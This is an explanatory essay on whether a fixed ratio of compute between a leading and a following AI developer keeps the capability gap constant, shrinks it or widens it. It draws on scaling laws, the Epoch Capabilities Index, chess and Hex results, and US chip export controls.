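# Does a constant compute ratio produce a constant, shrinking or widening AI capability gap?

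## Compute, capability and what it means to hold the ratio fixed

Compute, short for computing power, is the number of calculations available to train, test or run an artificial intelligence (AI) system. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists it with data and algorithms as one of the three technical inputs to AI. Companies and countries have very unequal amounts of compute, and since 2022 the United States has tried to limit how much China can get. The value of a compute advantage depends on more than the number of chips. If one side always has ten times the compute of the other, its AI might stay ahead by the same margin, or its lead might shrink or grow.

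The usual unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication. AI developers perform these on specialised chips, which cost tens of thousands of dollars each and run by the thousand in data centres. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives figures for one such chip, the Nvidia H800. The chip can perform at most about 10^15 FLOP a second (a one followed by 15 zeros), and a developer training a model gets perhaps 15 to 35% of that. At 30%, a training run of 10^24 FLOP takes 1,000 of these chips 39 days. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs a little under $2 million.

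### What developers use compute for

An AI developer uses its chips for research, final training runs and inference. Research includes running smaller trials, testing new ideas, generating artificial training data, and training whole models that never reach the public. In the final training run, the developer feeds a model very large amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well, then releases it as a named product. Inference is running the finished model to answer users.

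The final run is the most famous of the three and takes a surprisingly small share. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that final runs of released models took 9.6% of it. For two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, they put the share at 22.6% and 12.3%. These are shares of money. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the share of actual FLOP going to final runs is probably somewhat higher. Inference comes on top: according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's compute in 2025 went in roughly equal parts to research and development and to serving users. (Epoch AI is a research group that collects data on AI trends.)

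"Ten times the compute" can mean several things. A developer with ten times the chips of a rival may have a smaller advantage in its largest training run and a larger one in experiments, or the reverse. The size of a developer's final training run is also a poor guide to how much compute it uses for everything else. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that OpenAI used less compute in GPT-5's final training run than in GPT-4.5's, while its yearly spending on research and development compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion.

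### Effective compute

Better software can do the work of more chips. *The least understood driver of AI progress* (Ho, 2026) explains the standard measure of this, effective compute, which is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from software. If a new training method reaches a given level of ability with a third of the calculations, a developer with 10^24 FLOP can build what used to take 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the developer's effective compute is 3 × 10^24 FLOP. "Software" includes data as well as algorithms, and Ho thinks that cleaner and better-targeted data may account for most of the efficiency gain.

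Nobody knows the speed of these gains with much precision. Epoch AI's earlier *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every 8 months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), or falls by a factor of 2.8 a year. That estimate covers only pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Ho also counts the later stages, which teach a model to follow instructions and to reason at length, and guesses at a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. Ho warns that the guess could be different on another day.

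Two developers who share their methods can still have an effective compute ratio that differs from their physical one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) treats the efficiency gain as a function of scale, f(C), so that a new method needs only C/f(C) to match what the old method achieves with C. The two ratios are equal if f is constant, but if f rises with scale, the developer with more compute gains more from the same invention, and the effective ratio, measured in units of the old method, is larger than the physical one. There is some evidence that f does rise. The gain from using the Transformer, the design behind current language models, instead of an older design called the LSTM was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Those runs are tiny by present standards, and Ho is wary of extending the result to large ones.

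The effective ratio can also differ from the chip ratio if one side has better methods. A follower that copies its rival's discoveries avoids the work of making them.

### Scaling laws and loss

A scaling law is an observed regularity that links the compute used in training to how well the trained model performs. The best-studied ones concern loss. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its loss is its average error at this task, so lower is better. Each time the developer multiplies the compute, the loss falls by a predictable amount. The usual formula is

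L = L0 + A·C^(−α)

L is the loss and C is the training compute. L0 is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute a developer uses, because the next word in human writing can't always be predicted. The rest is the reducible loss. The constant A sets its size, and the exponent α sets how fast it falls as compute grows.

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses the values A = 1070, α = 0.155 and L0 = 1.7. With 10^24 FLOP, the formula gives a loss of about 1.90, of which 1.70 is irreducible and 0.20 reducible. At a loss of 1.90, the model assigns a typical probability of about 15% to the piece of text that actually comes next; a perfect predictor, with a loss of 1.70, would assign about 18%. Ten times the compute multiplies the reducible part by 10^(−0.155), or 0.70, which is a 30% reduction. Empirical estimates of the exponent differ. With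 an older estimate that the paper also tries, α = 0.057, ten times the compute reduces the reducible part by only 12%.

Loss is a model's average prediction error over a large body of text, most of it undemanding, so it does not directly measure the abilities a buyer of AI cares about, such as repairing a program or finding the flaw in a contract. Gundlach and colleagues concede that usefulness "may not be the same" as skill at predicting text. They suspect that most abilities improve steadily as loss falls and that some appear abruptly. Much of the dispute about capability gaps is about how loss translates into useful ability. Near 10^24 FLOP, a tenfold difference in compute produces a difference of 0.09 in loss, and two people who accept the same formula and constants can still disagree about whether that difference is small or large.

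### Why chip export controls depend on the link

US export controls restrict both AI chips and the means of making them. According to the Commerce Department's account in the Federal Register, the October 2022 rules put new limits on advanced computing chips, transactions for supercomputers, and goods for manufacturing semiconductors. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* adds that the US and several allies also control components that China finds hard to produce, such as the fast memory beside the processor. The US has tightened and loosened the chip rules several times since 2022, and in November 2026 it extended them to Chinese companies' remote use of American chips through data centres in other countries.

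The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), describes the long-run aim of US export controls as limiting Chinese companies' ability to obtain the compute they need to develop and deploy frontier AI models, meaning the most capable of their time. That aim makes sense only if less compute means less capable AI, or less of it. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) traces the policy to this belief. Officials had followed the research on scaling laws and concluded that access to the best chips would be necessary to build advanced AI. Compute is also the easiest input for a government to withhold. Sastry and colleagues point out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, whereas chips are physical objects from a highly concentrated supply chain.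 But the link from compute to capability can take many forms, which differ in how far a given shortage of chips sets back the side that has it.

### A growing ratio and a fixed ratio

People who predict a widening gap between American and Chinese AI may be making either of two claims. One is about the supply of chips. AI Frontiers raises the possibility that, after mid-2025, American firms build far larger clusters, the difference in access to chips grows, and American models pull further ahead. In this scenario the compute ratio, the leader's compute divided by the follower's, is rising. If the leader's compute grows tenfold a year and the follower's fivefold, a ratio of 10 becomes 20 after one year and 320 after five. It would not be surprising if the capability gap grew too.

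The other claim is that the capability gap widens even though the compute ratio stays at 10. This claim is about how capability depends on compute, so forecasts of chip production cannot support it. A record of a widening gap cannot support it either, unless the ratio was steady over the same years. The gap can also shrink while the ratio grows. In the model of Gundlach and colleagues, the richest developers raise their spending by a factor of 3.57 every year while a poor one keeps the same small budget. Their advantage in compute grows 580-fold after five years, but the gap in loss eventually closes.

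The second claim, which holds the ratio fixed, poses the harder problem. No two real rivals keep an exactly constant ratio, but the case is still of practical interest because it separates the effect of a lasting disadvantage from that of a worsening one, and because regulators sometimes think in ratios. For example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 rule, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, lets exporters apply to sell certain chips to China on condition that total shipments of the product there are at most half of its shipments to American customers.

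### Leader and Follower

The alternatives are easier to compare using two hypothetical developers, Leader and Follower. Leader starts with 10^24 FLOP of effective compute for training its best model, and Follower always has one tenth as much. Both amounts grow tenfold a year, so after t years Leader has 10^(24+t) FLOP and Follower has 10^(23+t).

| Year | Leader (FLOP) | Follower (FLOP) | Ratio | Difference (FLOP) |
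|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^24 | 10^23 | 10 | 9 × 10^23 |
| 1 | 10^25 | 10^24 | 10 | 9 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10 | 9 × 10^25 |
| 5 | 10^29 | 10^28 | 10 | 9 × 10^28 |

The ratio never changes, but the difference grows tenfold every year. Each year, Follower has exactly the compute that Leader had the year before. An argument about capability can start from any of these three facts.

The growth rate is a round number of about the right size. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimates that physical training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020. Multiplying that by software progress gives yearly growth in effective compute of 14x using the older estimate of 2.8x, or 50x using Ho's guess of 10x. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives over 10x for pretraining alone. The starting point of 10^24 is arbitrary. Stating the example in effective compute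 separates two questions that real cases mix together: how far a lead in chips produces a lead in effective compute, and how far a lead in effective compute produces better AI.

The capability gap is Leader's score minus Follower's on some stated measure at the same date. How it changes depends on how much capability each further tenfold increase in compute adds. If every increase adds the same amount, the gap is constant, because Leader is always one tenfold increase ahead. The gap shrinks if each increase adds less than the one before, as the formula for loss implies. It widens if each adds more than the one before, for instance because multiplying compute also multiplies capability. Even a small or shrinking gap could be decisive if some ability is of little use below a certain level and Leader reaches that level first.

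## The case for a constant gap: capability rises with the logarithm of compute

The case for a constant gap rests on the idea that capability depends on how many times a developer has multiplied its compute, rather than on how many FLOP it has added. As a formula:

capability = a + k·log C

In a log-linear relation, capability equals a + k log C, where C is effective compute, the logarithm is to base 10, and a and k are constants that both developers share. Going from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP raises log C from 24 to 25 and so adds k points of capability. Going from 10^28 to 10^29 also adds k points, though it takes 10,000 times as many extra calculations.

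Write R for the compute ratio. Whenever Leader has C, Follower has C/R, and the capability gap is

(a + k·log C) − (a + k·log(C/R)) = k·log R

C has cancelled out, so with R = 10, Leader is k points ahead in both year 0 and year 5, however large the difference in FLOP has become. The gap is also fairly insensitive to R. Raising R from 10 to 100 only doubles the gap, and cutting R from 10 to 5 leaves 70% of it.

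Why should capability follow a logarithm? One argument starts from the same scaling law that makes loss flatten out. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, consider a task that requires a model to get T pieces of text right in a row. If L is the reducible loss, the model gets each piece right with probability of about e^(−L), and all of them with probability e^(−LT). When failures are rare, the failure rate ε is therefore roughly LT. Putting in L = A·C^(−α) gives

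log(1/ε) ≈ α·log C − log(AT)

The left side is the number of "nines" of reliability (90% success is one nine, 99% is two), and it rises linearly with log C. With the exponent of 0.155 used earlier, Leader always fails about 70% as often as Follower, and halving the failure rate takes roughly 90 times the compute. The derivation makes the crude assumption that errors are independent, but it shows that the gap in reliability can stay constant while the gap in loss shrinks.

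### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Testing the formula on real models requires a scale that covers a wide range of capability. A single benchmark (a standard test for AI models) covers too narrow a range, because early models score close to zero on a hard one and the best models score near the top within a year or two. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which resembles item response theory, a branch of statistics that lets examiners compare students who sat different exams.

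The method gives each model one number, its capability M. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty D and a slope s. The expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(M − D)))

This is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the index. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%.

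Nobody observes M, D or s directly, so a computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once. Two models that were never scored on the same benchmark can still be compared if other models were scored on both benchmarks, because those scores put the benchmarks' difficulties on a common scale. Ho and colleagues fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and the fitted curves account for about 86% of the variation in scores.

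The index's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as with degrees Celsius. Epoch AI now fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The original paper used a different scale, on which the two models are 0.7 to 0.8 units apart, depending on the version of Claude. The calculation uses only benchmark scores and assumes nothing about compute, so researchers can look in the data for a relation between the index and compute.

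### The evidence for a straight line

Ho and colleagues plotted capability against the logarithm of training compute and found that the points fell roughly along a straight line. Across all models with known compute, each tenfold increase in compute was associated with a capability rise of about 0.51 units (95% confidence interval: 0.44 to 0.55). This probably overstates the effect of compute alone, because later models had better methods as well as more compute. The researchers therefore also looked within three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with a single recipe at several sizes. Within these families, a tenfold increase in compute added 0.39 units on average, or roughly ten points on the present index.

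The interval for all models is narrow, but each family estimate uses four models, and these estimates range from 0.28 to 0.46. Ho and colleagues also warn that the true relation might not be linear and that new methods might raise k, which would widen the gap at a fixed ratio. They had too little data to test this.

Other researchers have found similar patterns without using the index. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They found that, for a given developer and release period, ten times the compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. (Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 80% is odds of 4 to 1.) Models vary widely around this average. Among models from the same major developer, after allowing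 for release date, those at the 90th percentile were 41 times as compute-efficient as those at the 10th, so a single well-made or badly made model can outweigh Leader's whole advantage.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested the shape of the curve more directly. For thousands of models on six benchmarks, they estimated the score that the best 2% reach at each level of compute. They fitted a logistic curve in log compute to models from one period and checked it against models from the next. It predicted the newer models' scores slightly better than a more flexible curve. The curve hardly moved over time on four of the six benchmarks, but on mathematics it kept shifting upwards, so developers were getting higher scores from the same compute.

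There is also some evidence that capability rises a little more slowly than the logarithm of compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the task horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The logarithm of the task horizon is closely related to the capability scale of Ho and colleagues. The paper finds that this logarithm rises roughly in line with log compute over about four orders of magnitude, but with signs that each further multiplication of compute adds a little less. If so, the gap at a fixed compute ratio slowly shrinks. The comparison covers only two sets of models, so it can't settle the matter.

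### From a gap in points to a gap in months

A gap in index points means little to most people, and forecasters usually state leads in months. The conversion needs one more quantity, the growth factor G, by which effective compute grows in a year. Follower reaches Leader's present capability when it has Leader's present compute, which means growing by a factor of R. After t years it has grown by G^t. Setting G^t = R gives

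lag = ln R / ln G years

where ln is the natural logarithm (any base gives the same answer). For Leader and Follower, with R = 10 and G = 10, the lag is exactly 12 months. If effective compute grows only threefold a year, the same ratio produces a lag of about 25 months.

| Compute ratio | Lag at 3x growth a year | Lag at 10x | Lag at 50x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 months | 4 months | 2 months |
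| 5 | 18 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| 10 | 25 months | 12 months | 7 months |
| 100 | 50 months | 24 months | 14 months |

Figures from Ho and colleagues provide a rough check on the formula. They found that the best models' capability was rising by 0.55 units a year, so a tenfold advantage worth 0.39 to 0.51 units equals 8 to 11 months of progress. The formula gives the same range for growth of roughly 12x to 26x a year. The previous section's estimates of 14x and 50x give about 10 and 7 months.

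A constant lag therefore needs constant growth as well as a constant ratio. Suppose growth suddenly drops from tenfold to threefold a year. Follower's forward lag, the time it will need to reach Leader's present level, jumps from 12 months to 25. Its backward lag, the time since Leader was at Follower's present level, is still 12 months on that day because it reflects the years of fast growth. It then climbs to 25 months over the next 25 months. Follower falls further behind in time, but the gap in index scores stays at k points throughout.

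In practice, capability has not grown at a constant rate. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds that three of four measures, including the ECI, sped up with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress has been two to three times as fast among these models as among earlier ones. The best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, according to Epoch AI, so a ten-point gap now equals about nine months of progress, compared with about 17 months at half that speed.

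Growth in training compute could also slow. Longer training runs have supplied about a third of that growth since 2018, and Epoch AI notes that if runs stop getting longer, growth could slow after 2027 unless developers make up for it with more chips. Slower growth would lengthen Follower's lag even if Follower got its full share of every new chip.

### Forecasts of a steady lead

In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anson Ho, the lead author of the work behind the index, applies the constant-gap view to American and Chinese AI. Ho would "weakly guess" that the overall compute gap between the two countries has not changed much, and that this has kept the capability gap steady. The guess is weak partly because there are no good data on companies' total compute. The gap in training compute, which is easier to estimate, has grown somewhat, but some of the largest training runs produced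 models that were not the best of their time. Ho thinks the capability gap may well grow over the next few years if American companies build data centres faster than Chinese ones can, but that growth would come from a rising compute ratio.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips in 2024 and China about 15%, a ratio of five to one. It expected these shares to hold through 2027. In its scenario, China stays three to six months behind through 2028. If compute grows tenfold a year, a ratio of five would give a lag of about eight months. The group expects a shorter lag because American chips are spread over many companies, whereas China might gather most of its own into a single project. That project would have about 10% of the world's compute, against 15 to 20% for the leading American one. At the same growth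 rate, this ratio of 1.5 to 2 would give a lag of two to four months.

This forecast assumes that China concentrates its chips quickly and that smuggling continues at about the same rate. The group also assumes that discoveries leak between rivals, so neither side gets far ahead in methods. In the formula, this means both developers have the same a and k. After 2028, the group expects the lead to depend on policy, and thinks weak enforcement of chip controls could shrink it to almost nothing by 2030.

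### Is the logarithm a finding or a convention?

The main objection to the constant-gap view is that the index's units come from the statistical model. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this objection at length. On a benchmark with a slope of one, the logistic curve makes the step from 27% to 50% worth one unit and the step from 50% to 88% worth two. The scores don't require that ratio. Ho and colleagues themselves tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted the data equally well but makes the second step only 1.7 times the first.

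*General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* concedes that replacing one such curve with another would change only the fine detail. It puts more weight on the assumption that all benchmarks have curves of the same shape, differing only in position and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores establish the order of the models but not the distances between them. One could then stretch the upper end of the scale and turn a constant gap into a widening one without changing the ranking. IQ has the same problem, since nobody can show that the difference in intelligence between scores of 85 and 100 is as large as the difference between 130 and 145.

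Epoch AI accepts part of this. It says in its *FAQ* that a ten-point rise should in theory be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale, but that other things people care about need not be linear in index points.

The best reply is that equal steps on the scale lead to an observable prediction. If the score follows the logistic curve, the odds of success are e^(s(M − D)), and a lead of g points multiplies them by e^(s·g), regardless of the benchmark's difficulty or the follower's score. A ten-point lead should multiply the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and by about 8 on ARC-AGI, at any level of capability. The result from Mertens and colleagues has the same form. If Follower answers 50% of MMLU-Pro correctly, Leader should answer 69%; if Follower answers 90%, Leader should answer 95%. The gap in percentage points shrinks, but the ratio of the odds is 2.2 in both cases. This constant ratio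 could have turned out to be false, but the logistic curve successfully predicted Zhang and colleagues' later models, which is some evidence that it is at least roughly true.

The reply works best for games, where being good and winning are nearly the same thing. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) trained programs to play the board game Hex and rated them in Elo points, the system used in chess, where a given lead means the same odds of winning at every level. Each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 points. At that rate, Leader would beat Follower in about 95% of games, whether both were mediocre or excellent, until they approached perfect play.

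Outside games the reply is weaker. A ten-point lead translates into different odds on different benchmarks, because their slopes differ. According to the essay, benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, so the same lead makes a larger difference on the tests now in use. The odds of answering test questions are also not the same as ability. A model that beats another at programming contests 999 times in 1,000 is not obviously a thousand times better at programming. The data support a constant ratio of odds fairly well, but they can't show that this ratio is the right measure of how far ahead Leader is.

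Measuring the gap as a lag in months avoids the dispute over units, because k does not appear in ln R / ln G. Any scale that ranks the models in the same order gives the same lag. A steady lag, which the AI Futures Project expects, would therefore not be evidence that capability follows the logarithm of compute.

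## The case for a shrinking gap: diminishing and bounded returns

If AI improves less each year than it did the year before, Follower can stay exactly one year behind Leader and still get closer to it in ability. "Meek Models", by Gundlach and colleagues, makes the fullest version of this argument and is the source of the loss formula used earlier. In their model, the gap eventually closes even though the leader's compute advantage grows every year, which is a stronger result than the case for a shrinking gap at a fixed ratio needs.

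### A leader whose compute advantage keeps growing

The paper compares two developers who both start with a training budget of $1,000, enough for about 10^20 FLOP. The "meek" developer never spends more than that on a model, while the rich one multiplies its spending by 3.57 every year. Both train on the same kind of data and benefit equally from technical progress, and their models' loss L depends on training compute C by the same law, L = 1070·C^(−0.155) + 1.7. Cheaper hardware multiplies the compute a dollar buys by 1.4 a year, and better methods multiply the value of each FLOP by 2.8. The meek developer's effective compute therefore grows by a factor of 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 a year, and the rich developer's by 3.92 × 3.57 ≈ 14.

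The irreducible loss of 1.7 is the same for both, so it cancels out of the gap. With C0 for the starting compute and t for the number of years, the gap in loss is

A·(3.92^t·C0)^(−α) − A·(14^t·C0)^(−α)

Both terms fall towards zero. The rich developer's term falls faster, so at first the gap opens. Later the rich developer has little reducible loss left to remove, while the meek one is still improving, and the gap closes. Setting the derivative to zero gives the time of the peak:

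t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (α·ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years

| Years | Compute ratio | Gap in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | 67 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 580 | 0.18 |
| 10 | 340,000 | 0.09 |

The formula for the peak does not include the starting budget, so the years to the peak are counted from when a given budget could train the world's best model. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 for perhaps $25,000 to $50,000. On these numbers, the best models' lead over anyone still spending that much peaked in the early to mid 2020s. With the older exponent of 0.057, the peak comes after nine or ten years instead of three.

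The model assumes that the largest training runs grow fivefold a year, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still gives that as the recent trend. It also warns that growth would slow substantially if AI investments failed to earn enough revenue. But when Gundlach and colleagues let the growth stop after five years, the gap in loss hardly changed, because by then extra compute was lowering the rich developer's loss very little.

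The assumption of shared progress matters more. Fogelson and colleagues, an overlapping group of researchers, concede in their follow-up that leading companies may keep their best data and methods secret, but argue that the gap still closes in the long run unless shared progress stops altogether. This is correct, but it could take a very long time. With all the shared progress, the meek developer's reducible loss halves about every 3.3 years. If the developer got the cheaper hardware but none of the new methods, halving would take 13 years.

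The paper acknowledges that its data on training are inconclusive. It lacks estimates of training compute, so it uses a model's number of parameters (the internal values that training adjusts) as a rough stand-in, and developers publish that number only for open models. On this measure, the gap between small models and the best ones on MMLU-Pro appeared constant or growing. That is consistent with the theory, which predicts that the gap for models with 7 billion parameters will peak around 2027. But the largest MMLU-Pro gap in the paper, between cheap models and the best ones, came in 2023 and 2024, which its model of training did not predict. The data end in 2025, so they can do little to confirm a decline predicted to start around 2027.

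### The same calculation at a fixed ratio

Leader and Follower are an easier case for convergence, because Follower's compute grows as fast as Leader's. In year 0, Leader has 10^24 FLOP and Follower 10^23, so their reducible losses are

Leader: 1070 × (10^24)^(−0.155) = 1070 × 10^(−3.72) = 0.204

Follower: 1070 × (10^23)^(−0.155) = 1070 × 10^(−3.565) = 0.291

and the gap is 0.087. Two years later each has a hundred times as much compute:

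Leader: 1070 × (10^26)^(−0.155) = 1070 × 10^(−4.03) = 0.100

Follower: 1070 × (10^25)^(−0.155) = 1070 × 10^(−3.875) = 0.143

The gap is now 0.043, about half what it was.

| Year | Leader's reducible loss | Follower's reducible loss | Gap | Follower ÷ Leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.204 | 0.291 | 0.087 | 1.43 |
| 1 | 0.143 | 0.204 | 0.061 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.143 | 0.043 | 1.43 |
| 5 | 0.034 | 0.049 | 0.015 | 1.43 |

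For any compute ratio R, the gap equals (R^α − 1) times Leader's reducible loss. With R = 10, the multiplier stays at 0.43, so the gap shrinks from the first day as that loss falls. The gap halves about every two years, or every five years with the older exponent.

Follower's reducible loss also stays 43% higher than Leader's forever, so the table shows no convergence in proportional terms. But the two models do become very similar at predicting text. In year 0, Leader gives the next piece of text a typical probability of 14.9% and Follower gives it 13.7%. By year 5, the figures are 17.7% and 17.4%.

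Gundlach and colleagues also calculate how much human text an ideal observer would need to tell, with 95% confidence, which of two models predicts it better. The amount is about 2.65 divided by the gap in loss. For Leader and Follower, that is 30 pieces of text in year 0, 62 in year 2 and 180 in year 5. The number grows as the gap closes, but 180 pieces is still only about a paragraph. A human reader would need much more, and on a specialised subject the ideal observer might need less.

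### Can a tiny difference in loss hide a large one in ability?

Gundlach and colleagues raise this objection themselves, using arithmetic as an example. Suppose that one piece of text in a thousand is a digit that only someone who can add could predict. A model that can't add has to guess among ten digits, so its loss on those pieces is ln 10 ≈ 2.3, compared with nearly zero for a model that can. Learning to add lowers the average loss by only 0.0023, so Leader's advantage of 0.015 in year 5 is large enough to cover six such skills.

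The best argument for a shrinking gap is that predicting human text requires a limited number of abilities. Models learn the common ones first and then narrower ones, so the skills that Leader has and Follower lacks should become increasingly obscure. Follower also learns each of them a year later. This is plausible for most of what people write, but a skill can be rare in text and still be very valuable. Correct solutions to unsolved scientific problems are extremely rare in human writing, and a model that could produce them would be worth more than its average loss suggests.

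A harder problem for the argument is that developers now train models through reinforcement learning as well as by imitating human text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as writing a program, and the training strengthens whatever led to success. The floor of 1.7 is a property of human text and doesn't limit how good a program can be. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain whether their model holds when AI systems learn from their own synthetic data or from adaptively chosen data. This uncertainty matters more now than it did in 2025, because reasoning models get much of their ability from reinforcement learning.

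The paper can partly defend its claim of diminishing returns for the other feature that distinguishes reasoning models, the extra compute they use while answering. On one popular account, this compute can replace training compute, so a developer can halve one, double the other and get the same performance. If so, it has the same diminishing returns. For reinforcement learning itself, the paper suggests only that returns may diminish as a system approaches perfect play, which applies only to tasks where perfect play is possible.

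### Scores with a ceiling

If a best possible result exists, the gap shrinks toward zero whatever the loss formula and however developers train their models. Follower's score this year is Leader's score last year, so the gap equals the points Leader gained over the year. On a test marked out of 100, those yearly gains cannot add up to more than 100 points, so they may be large for a while but must eventually shrink toward zero. Fogelson and colleagues prove the general result, which also covers a growing compute ratio.

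The gap usually widens before it closes. With the odds ratio of 2.2 from Mertens and colleagues, Leader is 5 percentage points ahead on MMLU-Pro when Follower scores 5%, 19 points ahead at 40%, and 5 points ahead again at 90%. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (2025) fits a curve to MMLU-Pro scores that levels off near 95%. Close to that ceiling, ten times the compute adds only one or two points, and each further tenfold increase adds a little over a quarter of what the previous one did. A two-point lead for Leader would shrink to about half a point a year later.

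Gundlach and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they converted loss into scores on MMLU, an older multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. They also considered tasks that require several correct answers in a row, on which the leader's advantage lasts longer. If Leader answers 95% of questions correctly and Follower 90%, Leader gets five in a row right 77% of the time and Follower 59%, so a 5-point gap on single questions becomes an 18-point gap on runs of five. This gap also closes, but only when both are close to perfect on single questions.

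The obvious weakness of this evidence is that a ceiling may reflect the limits of the test rather than the limits of the ability. The curve for MMLU levelled off at 80% because no model in the data had scored higher. Gundlach and colleagues accept that scores may converge on a benchmark because the benchmark is narrow. When both developers approach full marks, researchers write a harder test, on which Leader may again be far ahead.

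Chess is a better example because the task itself sets the ceiling. In 2009 a program running on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. Fogelson and colleagues note that any budget smartphone can now defeat a world champion. A data centre could run a much stronger engine, but it could not beat the champion more often, because the phone already wins every time. According to the FAQ of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, the difference in strength between it and humans is now so large that it can hardly be measured.

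Chess engines playing one another also converge somewhat as both get more compute. The constant odds of winning in Hex lasted only until play was nearly perfect, and the best chess engines seem to be close to that point too. *Useful data*, a collection of Stockfish test results, reports something close to a fixed-ratio experiment, in which the engine running on eight processor threads played itself running on one. In games with ten seconds a side, plus a small increment, the eight-thread version was 327 Elo points stronger and 25% of games were draws. In games six times as long, which gave both sides six times the compute, its lead was only 179 points and 52% were draws. For another engine, Komodo Dragon 2.5, *time odds matches* reports that successive doublings of thinking time, from one second to sixteen, added 55, 47, 44 and 34 points.

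Some of this convergence arises because the rules of chess usually let a competent defender draw. Stockfish's developers note that the differences grow again if games start from positions that favour one side. They also describe 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws as a convincing win, although it corresponds to a small difference in Elo. A user therefore still has a reason to pay for Leader's engine if they have to beat Follower's engine, but not if they only want to beat a human.

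### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Many uses of AI, like beating a human at chess, need a certain level of ability and gain little from more. For these uses, how quickly that level becomes affordable matters most. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) described two effects of cheaper hardware and better methods. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance over time, which helps large developers as well as small ones.

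Falling costs therefore don't shrink the gap by themselves. Follower reaches Leader's present capability in twelve months, but Leader has improved further by then. Pilz and colleagues expected large investors to keep their advantage and to keep discovering new capabilities first. They allowed an exception for performance ceilings, which weaken the performance effect but leave the access effect intact. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so further improvement is worth almost nothing and smaller developers have had time to catch up. A ceiling can also be practical, as with a voice-controlled device that recognises a fixed set of commands and gains nothing from a model that understands rarer words.

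Recent estimates suggest that the access effect is very strong. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. At the average rate, a buyer with a tenth of the money waits about 11 months for the same performance. The cost falls fastest when a level of performance is new, at 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold after two years. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition removes it, in which case part of the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins rather than from a drop in the compute required.

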